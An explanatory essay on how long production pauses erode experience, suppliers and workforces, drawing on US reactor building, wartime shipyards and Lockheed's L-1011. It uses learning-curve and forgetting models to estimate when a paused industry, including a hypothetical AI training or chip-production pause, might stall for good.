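# How long pauses erode a technology's experience, suppliers and workforce, and whether AI would be affected

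## How a pause in building can make itself last

By 1990 American utilities had brought more than 100 commercial power reactors into service, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Construction starts had already stopped and did not resume until the 2010s. Of the four reactors begun in that decade, two cost more than double their original budget, and the owners of the other two abandoned them unfinished.

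One explanation is that the stop itself did much of the damage. When an industry stops building, its workers leave, its suppliers close and its methods fade, so the next project costs more and fewer customers order one. A halt that makes further building less likely in this way is a self-reinforcing stall. Defense planners have the same worry about shipyards and warhead plants. The worry now applies to artificial intelligence too, because some researchers want governments to be able to halt the training of more powerful systems, possibly for decades. If chipmaking and AI research decay the way American reactor building seems to have done, a temporary pause could last much longer than anyone intended.

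### The loop, step by step

Something outside the loop has to start it, and in the American case several things did, none of them related to lost skill. The trade magazine POWER (2018) counted more than 100 cancellations among about 230 reactor projects, nearly half of them after construction had begun. The reasons it listed included low forecasts of electricity demand, trouble with financing, state certification hurdles and competition from coal. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 then set the industry back further.

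The industry loses its workers next. Among the old wave's plants that were eventually finished, Shearon Harris in North Carolina was the last to break ground, in 1978. A site manager who was 35 that year would have been 70 when nuclear construction started at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2013. Younger workers can leave much sooner, because welders and electricians can work for other employers. In the American Nuclear Society's *Is the U.S. ready for nuclear construction to accelerate?* (2026), one contributor called craft labor the biggest vulnerability of the current revival and warned that training cannot wait until someone signs a contract. In China, by contrast, a steady stream of projects lets crews go from one site to the next, according to the MIT Climate Portal.

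Suppliers also drop out during a pause, though less visibly. A nuclear-grade supplier is certified to make parts under nuclear quality-assurance rules, usually with an "N-stamp" in the United States. Kozeracki, Vlahoplus and colleagues (2024) found in *Pathways to Commercial Liftoff*, a US Department of Energy study of how to revive reactor building, that getting certified can take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A valve maker that expects no reactor orders has little reason to keep paying for certification. By 2024 no American forge could make the largest parts for the AP1000, the Westinghouse design at Vogtle, so builders had to buy them abroad. According to World Politics Review's *The U.S. Nuclear Energy Revival Has a Major Blind Spot*, Westinghouse chose a metal fabricator with almost no nuclear background as its main component maker for Vogtle. The fabricator's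 only link to the industry was that it had bought a bankrupt nuclear company, which had already lost its nuclear assets.

Departing people and firms leave behind drawings, procedures and test reports, but these records omit much of what the builders knew. New crews also work slowly and make mistakes, so some of what they build fails inspection and has to be redone. The owner then pays for the same labor twice, and the delay adds interest on money already borrowed.

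Buyers and lenders then become more cautious. According to Kozeracki and colleagues, demand for follow-on projects may shrink once an overrun exceeds about 20 percent. Vogtle's overrun was far larger. Energy Connects' *A Global Nuclear Power Renaissance Isn't Living Up to the Hype* quotes David Fishman, an energy consultant, who called it the moment when American companies "completely lost faith in their ability to build new nuclear domestically". The American Nuclear Society's *What hurdles stand in the way of nuclear power's global expansion?* describes a cycle in which each new project looks riskier than the last and financing costs rise, so the next reactor costs more even if its builders have forgotten nothing.

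Part of the stall can be explained without any loss of skill. If costs fall with repetition, every utility would rather buy the fifth reactor than the first, which Kozeracki and colleagues call the "first mover disadvantage". They describe a similar impasse over design work, in which developers are reluctant to pay for a finished design before they have orders, while buyers expect construction to begin promptly once they sign. Either problem could also stall a new product in an industry that had never paused, so a shortage of orders is weak evidence of lost skills.

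The loop can end if buyers become willing to pay more, because the critical pause length is the length of pause after which restart cost exceeds what they will pay. The World Nuclear Association reports that in June 2026 the Department of Energy announced conditional commitments for up to $17.5 billion in loans to help buy long-lead parts for as many as ten AP1000s. Technology companies have also signed a series of contracts for nuclear power. A customer with enough money or patience may be able to restart an industry that ordinary utilities have abandoned, though the loans are conditional and working reactors are still a long way off.

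### What a pause can destroy, and what may survive it

Experience, suppliers and trained people can all disappear during a pause, but not necessarily together. Experience belongs partly to the organization, because it includes the order in which crews do the work and their shared sense of which welds tend to fail. A company can keep every employee and still lose that experience if they spend ten years doing something else. If many workers leave, it can still keep most of its experience, provided the supervisors stay and train the replacements. Suppliers are a separate problem because the main builder does not decide whether they stay in business.

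Equipment and records are more likely to survive a pause. The Metropolis Works in Illinois, the only American plant that turns uranium oxide into the form needed for enrichment, shut in 2017 for lack of business and restarted in July 2023. Several utilities hold licenses, valid for 40 years, to build and run new reactors. But idle plants and machines have to be mothballed, meaning kept in a condition from which they can be restarted, and an owner who sees no future orders may prefer to sell a machine for scrap.

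Records don't preserve everything workers know, because some of it is tacit knowledge, which people use in practice but have not written down. Acquisition Talk's *The reason bureaucratic planning doesn't resolve weapons risk* (2021) credits the term to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a stricter definition from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied the design of nuclear weapons. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly, and perhaps nobody can, so no document can fully store it or pass it on.

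A bread recipe lists the flour, water, yeast and oven temperature, but the cook has to judge by feel when the dough is ready. Someone who has worked beside a good baker learns this in a few loaves, while someone with only the recipe may ruin a dozen first but will still learn it eventually. A skill that people describe as lost may likewise be recoverable through trial and error.

Physicists have underrated this kind of skill before. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had not taken seriously. The story shows that practical skill mattered, but not how quickly it fades.

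A pause in building also does not erode all skills equally. While reactor construction had nearly stopped, American operators got much better at running the reactors they had. The fleet's average capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that it delivers, rose from 50 percent in the early 1970s to above 90 percent by 2002 and has stayed around there since. Operators improved because they ran reactors every day, so any skill the country lost would have been in building them.

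### Other explanations for a bad restart

A late and expensive restart doesn't by itself show that the pause did damage, because it can have other causes. One is first-of-a-kind cost, the extra cost of building a design for the first time, whether or not the industry has paused. The AP1000 reactor allows a rough check. China, which has added reactors steadily for 25 years, began building four AP1000s in 2009 and 2010. Those also ran well behind schedule, though they took less time than the American ones, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Vogtle Unit 3 Has Started Commercial Operations. What's Next for the AP1000?*. Some of the delay evidently came from the design. The long American pause can explain at most the rest, and Chinese and American projects differ in many other ways.

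Builders may also start before they have finished the design, as they did at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. They may manage the work badly, under contracts that give the parties little shared interest in success. Regulators may tighten the rules partway through a project. In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set new requirements for the AP1000's shield building, which forced design changes and delay.

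Demand for reactors may also have disappeared for reasons unrelated to building skill. Between 1992 and 2005, American companies added about 270,000 megawatts of gas-fired plants, compared with 14,000 megawatts of nuclear and coal combined. Since coal slumped alongside nuclear, this points more to the low investment risk of gas plants than to anything specific to reactor crews. It also makes the 1990s a poor decade in which to look for a self-reinforcing stall, because utilities might not have ordered reactors even if the industry had been in perfect practice.

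These explanations are hard to rule out because a pause can cause some of them. For example, managers who have never built a reactor may start construction with a half-finished design because nobody around them remembers the problems this caused last time. The way costs are classified can hide this overlap. Kozeracki and colleagues class the training of a new workforce and the maturing of suppliers at Vogtle as first-of-a-kind costs. This is sensible for estimating the cost of the next AP1000, where they should not recur. But an industry that had kept building since 1980 would probably have spent less on both, so the pause may be responsible for part of these costs.

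### Three versions of an AI pause

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to training more capable AI systems, with or without a halt to making AI chips. The idea has support inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for an actual pause in frontier training, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. Most proposed limits on AI development are meant to be temporary, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that how to end them has received little attention. Part of that question is how difficult and expensive it would be to resume development.

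The mildest kind of pause stops training but lets chip production and the use of existing models continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind. The treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a little less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required, and would subject runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> to inspection. Chip factories could keep working under monitoring, but the treaty's governing council could cap their output at roughly the level needed for replacement and modest growth. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes much the same regime.

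Both plans also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, so the people who do that research would be most at risk of losing their skills. Scher and colleagues put their number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Chipmakers would keep their customers to the extent that demand comes from using models rather than training them. This would somewhat resemble American nuclear power after 1990, when operators still had work but builders did not. AI has one advantage over nuclear power, which is that a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy exactly. Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte.

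A stricter version stops production of AI chips as well. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines a "Chip Production Moratorium", a worldwide pause in making new AI chips, which a few dozen advanced plants produce. Under such a moratorium, the plants, their suppliers and their engineers would all lose work. The stock of usable chips would also shrink, since an AI chip typically serves for only a few years. Milder forms exist, such as the production quotas that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes among the possible tools.

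Scher and colleagues suggest that if governments decommissioned both existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, though they offer no calculation for that figure. They count the delay as an advantage, because a government that broke the agreement could not race ahead before others intervened.

The third version is a collapse of AI investment and use altogether. Nobody proposes it as a policy, and it can hardly be called deliberate, but it most resembles what happened to reactor builders, who lost their customers. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an International Monetary Fund scenario in which AI disappoints, or AI companies earn far less than expected, and investors lose confidence. US investment and Asian exports fall, stock markets plunge, and world growth in 2028 is as much as 1.3 percentage points lower. The fund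 stresses that this is not a forecast, but its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, has warned of a sudden drop in investment confidence and a withdrawal from AI, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*. A bust could leave data centers with few customers to pay for their upkeep.

### What would count as a good test

Evidence on the loop comes from economic models, factory production records, the cost histories of national reactor programs, official inquiries, counts of suppliers and audits of shipyards. It also comes from attempts to recover lost processes, restarts of idle plants, and the aftermath of investment busts and research cuts. A convincing test would compare the same product before and after a gap, and would include a producer that kept going for comparison. The gap would have to begin for reasons unrelated to the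 product's cost, and longer gaps should do more harm than short ones. The test would also have to measure other possible causes, which is where studies most easily go wrong.

An influential study of Lockheed's aircraft production had found large losses from organizational forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes how Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski went back to cost data for Lockheed's L-1011 and the McDonnell Douglas MD-80. When they accounted for strikes, parts shortages, and grounded aircraft whose owners might demand components from unfinished planes, forgetting explained much less of the costs. Costs rose only slightly around a strike before returning to normal. But supervisors and managers stayed at work during the strikes and filled in on the production line, whereas in a thirty-year gap they would retire along with the other workers.

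## Economic models of learning and forgetting

Many pauses are longer than a short strike but shorter than a thirty-year gap. Economists model the effects of these pauses with two rules, one for how experience lowers cost and one for how experience fades. Together, the rules give a critical pause length and show which unknown quantities determine whether a stall becomes permanent.

### The learning curve

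The idea that each unit gets cheaper as a factory builds more of them comes from aircraft production. The economist John Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, recounts how the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright found in 1936 that the labor hours for the Nth airframe fell in proportion to N<sup>−1/3</sup>. Each doubling of the number built therefore cut labor by about 21 percent. The general form is

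c = c<sub>0</sub> · E<sup>−b</sup>

Here c is the cost of the next unit, and E is the experience stock, meaning past production that still counts toward present skill. The constant c<sub>0</sub> is the cost when E equals one, and b sets how steeply cost falls as E grows. Each doubling of E multiplies cost by 2<sup>−b</sup>, so cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2<sup>−b</sup>, called the learning rate. A learning rate of 20 percent, close to Wright's figure, corresponds to b ≈ 0.322. If cost is 100 at one unit of experience, it falls to 80 at two units, to 64 at four units and to about 26 at 64 units.

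Kenneth Arrow built a theory of economic growth on this regularity in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). Robert Solow and other economists had concluded that machines alone could not explain the previous two centuries of growth, and they treated technical progress as something that came with time. Arrow called such trend projections "a confession of ignorance" and complained that no government could act on them. He tied progress to investment, because each new machine changes the conditions of production and gives people new problems to solve. Geanakoplos notes that Arrow thought people learned from new problems and not from repeating old ones.

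Firms in Arrow's model invest less than would be best for everyone because some of the benefit of what they learn goes to others. This is still the standard argument for subsidizing a young industry. But experience in the model never fades, so a pause would only stop costs from falling further. Builders could return after thirty years and resume at the same costs as when they stopped.

### Adding forgetting

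To let experience fade, economists add a second rule:

E(t+1) = (1 − δ) · E(t) + q(t)

E(t) is the experience stock at the start of year t, and q(t) is output, the number of units built that year. The forgetting rate, δ, is the share of the stock lost in a year. If output holds steady, the stock levels off when each year's losses equal that year's additions, or δE = q, which gives E = q/δ. An industry that builds ten units a year settles at about 33 units of experience if δ is 30 percent and at 200 if δ is 5 percent, no matter how many units it has built in the past.

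A slowdown therefore erodes experience, as a halt does. If output halves permanently, the experience stock eventually halves too, which raises unit cost by 25 percent at a 20 percent learning rate. The forgetting rate determines how soon this increase arrives, but not its size.

Benkard (1999), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found strong support for a model of this kind in data on Lockheed's aircraft production. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski later challenged this work, and measured forgetting rates differ widely between factories. Benkard also found that only some of a firm's experience carries over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. A builder that switches to a new design can therefore lose experience even without a pause. If half the stock of experience carries over, the first unit of the new design costs 25 percent more than the last unit of the old one. Someone who sees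 only the total cost can't tell this first-of-a-kind cost from the effect of forgetting.

### A five-year halt

Suppose an industry has 64 units of experience and a 20 percent learning rate, and then builds nothing for five years. The two forgetting rates below are illustrative, not estimates for any real industry.

At δ = 30 percent, the industry keeps 0.7<sup>5</sup> of its stock, or about 17 percent. E falls to about 10.8, and unit cost rises by about 78 percent. At δ = 5 percent, E falls only to about 49.5, and unit cost rises by about 9 percent.

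Recovery would take 53 more units in the fast-forgetting case and 14 or 15 in the slow one if builders could produce them all at once. In practice it takes more, because forgetting continues while they rebuild. An industry with δ at 30 percent needs 19.2 units a year just to hold its stock of experience at 64. If it resumes at that pace, it closes 30 percent of the remaining gap each year but never fully recovers. After five years and 96 units, its costs are still 5 percent above the old level. If it doubles the pace, its stock passes 64 before the end of the second year, after it has built at most 77 units.

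Recovery is also slow when forgetting is slow. With δ at 5 percent, making 3.2 units a year holds the stock at 64, and an industry that resumes at that pace takes about nine years to get within 5 percent of its old cost. But its cost at restart is only 9 percent above the old level, so the increase would deter few customers.

### The critical pause length

Buyers' limits can now enter the calculation. Let m be the most they will pay, divided by unit cost at the start of the pause. After T years without output, the experience stock is (1 − δ)<sup>T</sup> times its starting value, so unit cost is (1 − δ)<sup>−bT</sup> times its starting value. The critical pause length, T∗, is the T at which that multiple equals m. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

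T∗ = ln(m) / (b · (−ln(1 − δ)))

If buyers will accept a 50 percent increase (m = 1.5), T∗ is about 3.5 years at δ = 30 percent and about 25 years at δ = 5 percent. The table gives T∗ in years for other values, all at a 20 percent learning rate.

| Most buyers will pay (m) | δ = 5% | δ = 10% | δ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the old cost | 11.0 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 times | 24.6 | 12.0 | 3.5 |
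| 2 times | 42.0 | 20.4 | 6.0 |

The row for 1.2 may be closer to expectations in the reactor market, since Kozeracki and colleagues warned of a 20 percent overrun. The comparison is loose because they measured overruns against a budget, not against costs before a pause.

The formula does not include the starting stock of experience. An industry with 640 units of experience reaches its limit at the same time as one with 64, because both lose the same fraction each year and the proportional rise in cost depends only on that fraction. A long history of building therefore gives an industry no extra time, unless it has also made buyers willing to pay more or left better records.

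After T∗, the stall perpetuates itself as long as m stays constant. At δ = 30 percent, unit cost rises about 12 percent for each year of the pause, and in few markets would the price buyers will pay rise that fast. At δ = 5 percent, unit cost rises about 1.7 percent a year. If buyers' willingness to pay grows by 2 percent a year, perhaps because rival products are getting more expensive, an industry that forgets at this slower rate never stalls permanently. Better tools or materials from other industries would have the same effect if they cut the cost of building by 2 percent a year.

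### A floor under the losses

For long pauses, the formula gives absurdly high costs. After thirty years at δ = 30 percent, unit cost would be about 31 times its level before the pause, or eight times the cost of the first unit. Even an industry that had lost all its experience should only return to roughly the cost of its first unit, and real industries keep some of their experience. Drawings and test reports survive, some workers go on practicing related skills, and builders in other countries may still be making the same product.

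A more realistic model divides the stock in two. Let φ be the share that never decays, while the rest fades at rate δ. After T years without output, unit cost relative to its starting level is

[φ + (1 − φ)(1 − δ)<sup>T</sup>]<sup>−b</sup>

If the industry has recorded half its experience in a form that never decays, φ is 0.5. The five-year halt at δ = 30 percent then raises cost by about 19 percent instead of 78. The increase can never exceed 25 percent, however long the halt lasts, because the stock of experience can never fall by more than half. Buyers who will accept a 50 percent increase will still buy after a century-long halt, so this stall never locks in.

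The lowest floor that prevents lock-in is φ = m<sup>−1/b</sup>, which is about 28 percent of the starting stock for m = 1.5 and about 57 percent for m = 1.2. An industry with half its experience on record could therefore still get stuck if its buyers were as strict as m = 1.2. With φ = 0.5 and m = 1.2, the critical pause length would be between five and six years at δ = 30 percent and about 39 years at δ = 5 percent.

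The floor thus matters as much as the forgetting rate, because it determines whether the industry can ever lock itself out, while the rate determines only how soon. The floor is also much harder to measure. Two industries could each lose 30 percent of their experience in the first year of a pause, one with no floor and a forgetting rate of 30 percent, the other with a floor of one half and the rest of its experience fading at 60 percent a year. Costs in both would rise 12 percent that year. After ten years, the first industry's costs would have more than tripled, while the second's would be up 25 percent and would rise no further. No study of a one-year gap could tell these industries apart, and most interruptions of factory production are short.

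It is also unclear what belongs in the floor. Records count only if newcomers can use them, and they leave out tacit knowledge. Even perfect records may be worth little if customers no longer want the design. A company can raise the floor deliberately, for example by paying idle designers through a gap in orders. Newcomers may also relearn a documented process much faster than its inventors learned it. If they do, the ordinary learning curve overstates the cost of a restart, because it treats regaining lost experience as no easier than gaining it the first time.

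### When history decides the outcome

With no floor, or a low one, the same technology and the same customers can lead to either a stable industry or none at all. Suppose buyers in the fast-forgetting industry order 19.2 units a year as long as cost is at most 1.5 times its old level, and none if it is higher. If the industry has 64 units of experience, it will stay there indefinitely. Cost reaches the buyers' limit when experience falls to about 18.2 units. An industry that restarts with more experience than that climbs back toward 64 units, while one that has fallen below it gets no orders and keeps losing experience.

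Competition complicates this picture because firms consider future experience when they set prices. *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski, Kryukov and colleagues, 2010) models two firms that compete for one buyer per period. Each firm has a level of know-how between 1 and 30, and its cost falls as the level rises, until level 15. The firm that makes the sale gains a level. Either firm may also lose a level, with probability 1 − (1 − δ)<sup>e</sup>, where e is its current level, so a firm with more know-how is more likely to lose a level. δ applies to each level of know-how in each period, so it is not an annual rate like the ones above. At δ = 0.0275, a firm at level 15 has about a one-in-three chance of losing a level in any period.

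An equilibrium in this model is a pair of pricing plans, each the best reply to the other. Besanko and colleagues found that there is only one equilibrium if firms never forget. In it, both firms eventually reach the bottom of their cost curves and stay there. With moderate forgetting, firms can lose know-how as well as gain it, and there can be several equilibria. At a learning rate of 15 percent and δ = 0.0275, for example, the firms may compete hard at the start and then share the market on similar terms. With the same costs and demand, they may instead fight a price war whenever their know-how is equal, until one pulls ahead and holds its lead.

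Which of these outcomes occurs depends on what the firms expect. If both believe there is room for two experienced producers, neither has much reason to sell at a heavy loss to hold the other back. If they believe only one can prosper, each cuts its price to try to be that one. Forgetting makes each sale more important, because the firm that wins it gains know-how and also denies its rival the practice needed to keep up. Besides cancelling part of the learning, forgetting can therefore make firms price more aggressively and leave the market more concentrated.

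In the basic version of the model, some firm makes a sale in every period, so the whole industry cannot stall. But a firm that falls behind may never catch up with an active rival. This may describe a national industry that resumes building when its foreign competitors never stopped, at least where customers are free to buy from either.

### Subsidies and series of orders

If an industry has fallen below its threshold, someone has to pay for units that cost more than ordinary buyers will accept. In the worked example, the extra cost is small. After five years at δ = 30 percent, the industry has 10.8 units of experience and its unit cost is 1.78 times the level before the halt, against a limit of 1.5. If builders work fast enough that forgetting during the program is negligible, only the first eight units exceed the limit. A government could cover the excess on those eight, which totals slightly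 more than the cost of one unit before the halt, and then withdraw.

The industry would survive the end of the subsidy only if buyers then ordered at least about 5.5 units a year. With fewer orders, it would lose experience faster than it gained any and fall back below the threshold, so the subsidy would have to be permanent. At δ = 5 percent, one unit a year would be enough.

A committed series of orders could achieve the same result without a subsidy. A customer who signed up for 18 units in quick succession would pay more than the limit for the first eight but save enough on the other ten to bring the average just below it. A series also spreads one-time costs that the learning curve leaves out, such as recertifying suppliers. If restarting costs an extra K, a lone buyer pays all of it, while each buyer in a group of 18 pays K/18. But the customer has to keep buying through the eight overpriced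 units, and the builder has to pass on the later savings. Utilities that want only one or two reactors each would need to pool their orders, and the first-mover disadvantage would discourage them from joining early.

Builders might carry the early losses themselves. Benkard (2000), in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft*, combined his estimates of production costs with a model in which entry, exit, prices and sales all depend on firms' decisions. The model can account for manufacturers selling aircraft for long periods at less than the next one costs to make, because those sales give them experience that lowers their later costs. A firm will do this only if it expects enough later sales and can borrow until they arrive, and both conditions would be hard for a builder to meet after a long stall.

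All of these remedies assume that building causes the fall in cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that governments often justify support for an industry by hoping to move it down its learning curve until it can compete. But causation could also run the other way, since a product that gets cheaper for other reasons will sell more. To separate the two effects, they studied American production in the Second World War, when military need determined orders and price mattered little. They attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a trend that would have continued without it.

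If the same were true of the industry in the example, b would be roughly half as large and every critical pause length in the table would double. The five-year halt at δ = 30 percent would raise cost by about 33 percent, and buyers willing to accept an increase of up to 50 percent would still place orders. A subsidy would bring costs down more slowly than its supporters hoped, but the industry would not need one to restart.

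## Factory records and laboratory tests of how fast experience is lost

How soon a paused industry becomes too expensive for its buyers depends largely on how fast it loses experience, and researchers disagree widely about that rate. For the American yards that built cargo ships during the Second World War, published estimates range from nearly all of a yard's experience lost within a year to none. Much of the disagreement is about what else was changing in the yards and factories while they were supposedly losing experience.

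### How individuals lose a skill

An organization can lose experience because its people get rusty or because they leave. Laboratory studies can isolate the first cause. In one such study, *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989), Charles Bailey examined how people forget a task they have learned. According to the summary in David and Brachet's *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011), skill decay depended most on how much a person had learned and how much time had passed.

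Skill loss also depends on the type of task. People lose the most skill at procedural tasks, which follow a fixed sequence of steps, and they lose speed more readily than accuracy. Skill at continuous-control tasks, such as steering a car, lasts better, probably because these tasks give constant feedback. A driver who drifts toward the curb sees it and corrects, while someone who assembles a pump from memory and leaves out a washer may learn of the mistake only when the pump leaks.

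David and Brachet point out that most research on organizational forgetting covers industries where the work is procedural. The measured rates may therefore be too high for work such as design, where people rarely repeat the same steps. A firm may also lose less knowledge than its individual workers forget, because a worker who returns from a break can usually ask a colleague.

### Wartime ships

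Sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 standard Liberty ships over four years, which was by far the longest production run of a single ship design at that time. Labor productivity rose by about 40 percent a year for three years. The economist Robert Lucas admired "the cleanness of the experiment" because the yards seemed to be building the same ship over and over with the same equipment.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used wartime ship production to test whether experience fades in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). According to Benkard, this study and a later one of service franchises found that 75 to 85 percent of experience is kept from one month to the next. At that rate, 3 to 14 percent of the original experience remains after a year. If unit cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of experience, a six-month halt would raise it by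 37 to 74 percent.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the rate and found much less forgetting, possibly none. He built his data from primary records in the National Archives, which let him control for changes in the mix of ships, try other forms of the learning curve, and examine how forgetting related to labor turnover.

Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, built only standard Liberty ships until April 1943. It then took on 30 emergency tankers, and its labor hours per ship became unusually erratic while it built them. It later moved to Victory ships, which were heavier and more complex. An analyst who treated all these ships as the same product could mistake the extra work on a harder ship for lost skill.

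The equipment was changing as well. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) showed that economists had measured each yard's capital by counting its shipways, the berths where crews assemble hulls. The number of shipways hardly changed, but the yards kept adding cranes, welding gear and space for prefabrication. At Calship, the first two rounds of investment paid for 14 shipways and their supporting facilities, but they came to only a third of what the government eventually authorized there. Because cumulative output grew alongside the equipment, economists attributed to cumulative output much of the productivity growth that the equipment had caused.

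Some other gains also had little to do with practice. Crews built the earliest ships while the yards were still under construction, and the low productivity of that period may explain half of the later improvement. Quality also fell. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, which Thompson traced to poor supervision and to defective welding by crews who earned bonuses for speed. He found that learning explained almost none of the improvement at Calship once he had accounted for equipment, production methods, use of capacity and quality.

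If practice contributed so little, the yards had little to forget. Leaving investment out of the analysis could also make it look as if yards forgot when they hadn't. When a new crane makes the latest ships cheaper to build, an analyst who tracks only output may attribute the savings to experience from the most recent ships, which makes older experience look worthless.

The raw figures show some sign of decline, since the last Liberty ship at each of the four largest yards took more labor than the yard's best one. Calship needed 475,000 hours for its last ship, compared with a record of 406,000 about a year earlier, and the Oregon yard needed 530,000, compared with 294,000. Experienced workers may have left, or the yards may have been shifting their efforts to other ships. Thompson's later estimates rest on better data than the earlier ones, so the wartime yards are now only weak evidence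 for fast forgetting. The yards were also busy throughout, so their records are poor evidence of how idleness affects experience.

### Lockheed's L-1011

Lockheed's records are more useful because its output varied widely. When production is steady, Benkard notes, a learning rate of 20 percent with no forgetting can fit the data as well as a learning rate of 25 percent with some forgetting. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984, and its annual output ranged from 4 to 42 as air travel boomed and slumped. Benkard obtained the direct labor hours for all but the last 12 planes. The hours cover parts fabrication, assembly and flight testing, but not the large sections that subcontractors made, such as the wing.

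Labor hours per aircraft at first fell as a learning curve would predict. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first. Hours then began to rise, even though cumulative output was still growing. They reached a late peak at the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

An ordinary learning curve fits the first 112 aircraft well but the full production run badly. When Benkard allowed experience to fade in his model, the unexplained variation fell by more than three-quarters. In his preferred estimate, Lockheed lost 4 percent of its existing experience each month, which compounds to 39 percent over a year.

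Benkard's estimate depends partly on how he treated the L-1011-500, a version of the aircraft with a shorter fuselage that entered production in 1978. He found that only about 70 percent of experience carried over between it and the older versions. When he assumed that all of it did, the extra labor hours caused by the new version were counted as forgetting, and the estimated annual loss rose to 45 percent. The estimates in his tables range from 39 to 49 percent.

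Benkard's learning rate, 36 percent, is also much steeper than the 20 percent in the earlier examples. Together, his two preferred estimates imply that a year without production would raise the labor needed per aircraft by about 36 percent. If labor were the only cost, buyers who would accept at most a 50 percent increase would be gone after about 16 months.

Some of this loss may have come from Lockheed's labor contract. Aircraft workers had "displacement rights", which let senior employees claim better jobs as they opened up. The company then had to fill each vacated job with an existing employee where it could, even if that person needed retraining. One opening could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. In a layoff, senior workers could take junior workers' positions. Crews also worked on a single assembly for up to four weeks, so they rarely repeated some tasks.

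Benkard doubted that forgetting matters in every industry where people learn by building. He noted that the three industries with documented forgetting at the time (aircraft, ships and service franchises) all relied heavily on labor and had fairly high turnover. He also thought a firm might slow its losses, for example by avoiding layoffs or arranging to rehire the people it let go.

### Strikes and missing parts

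Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski attributed much of Lockheed's apparent forgetting to strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had seen how changes in output affected an assembly line when they worked on the costs of the MD-80 as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. Clement reports that the model they built with Kleiner closely tracked the MD-80's actual costs, even when those costs rose as the company increased output to meet new orders.

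Benkard had already considered strikes. Lockheed's machinists walked out for the last three months of 1977, when output was low anyway, and labor hours peaked more than two years later. When he added the strike to his model, its effect was small and statistically insignificant. The dispute over the L-1011 is therefore largely about parts shortages. Kleiner and his co-authors had no data on Lockheed's shortages and used a proxy, so their result for the L-1011 is less convincing than their result for the MD-80.

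Shortages and forgetting are hard to separate because both raise costs when production picks up after a slump. The factory has to train new workers just as its suppliers are struggling to fill larger orders. If the suppliers are struggling because they laid off their own workers during the slump, the costs that a model attributes to missing parts are also damage from the slowdown, although that damage occurred outside the company that assembles the aircraft. Which firm lost the skill doesn't matter to a buyer deciding whether to order.

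### Workers who leave and workers who stay

Company-level records usually can't show whether workers forgot what they had learned or took it with them when they left. David and Brachet could separate the two because they had records of individual paramedics in Mississippi. They reconstructed each paramedic's experience from about 613,000 ambulance runs for injured patients between 1991 and 2005. They measured performance from 2001 onward by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at a hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers chose ambulances by distance and availability, so experienced paramedics did not systematically get easier cases.

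Ambulance companies kept about 70 percent of their experience from one quarter to the next, or 24 percent over a year. They kept 77 percent per quarter of the experience of paramedics who stayed, but only 37 percent of the experience of those who had left. Skill decay among those who stayed was therefore 23 percentage points, and the effect of turnover was the 40-point gap between the two groups. If a beginner replaced the average paramedic, turnover would account for about 62 percent of the total loss.

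These companies forgot faster than Lockheed, but their performance suffered much less. Each doubling of a paramedic's experience shortened a run by only about 2.5 percent. A year away would leave a paramedic with roughly a quarter of the original experience, which on the same curve would add just under two minutes to an average run. In a separate test, each additional day since a paramedic's last injury case added about one second. Forgetting quickly does little harm where experience made little difference to begin with, so the effect of a pause depends on the learning rate as well as the forgetting rate.

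Some knowledge in car manufacturing lasts longer. Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015), in *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, studied 295 companies that supplied parts to a carmaker. Each year, the suppliers lost about 16 percent of the quality gains from ordinary production experience and about 13 percent of the gains from improvement projects.

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed production data from a car assembly plant to study where the plant's knowledge was held. Workers were important in finding problems, but most of what the plant learned did not stay with individual workers. When a second shift started some weeks after the first, its defect rates were close to those the first shift had reached by then, evidently because the new workers benefited from fixes already made to the equipment and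 procedures.

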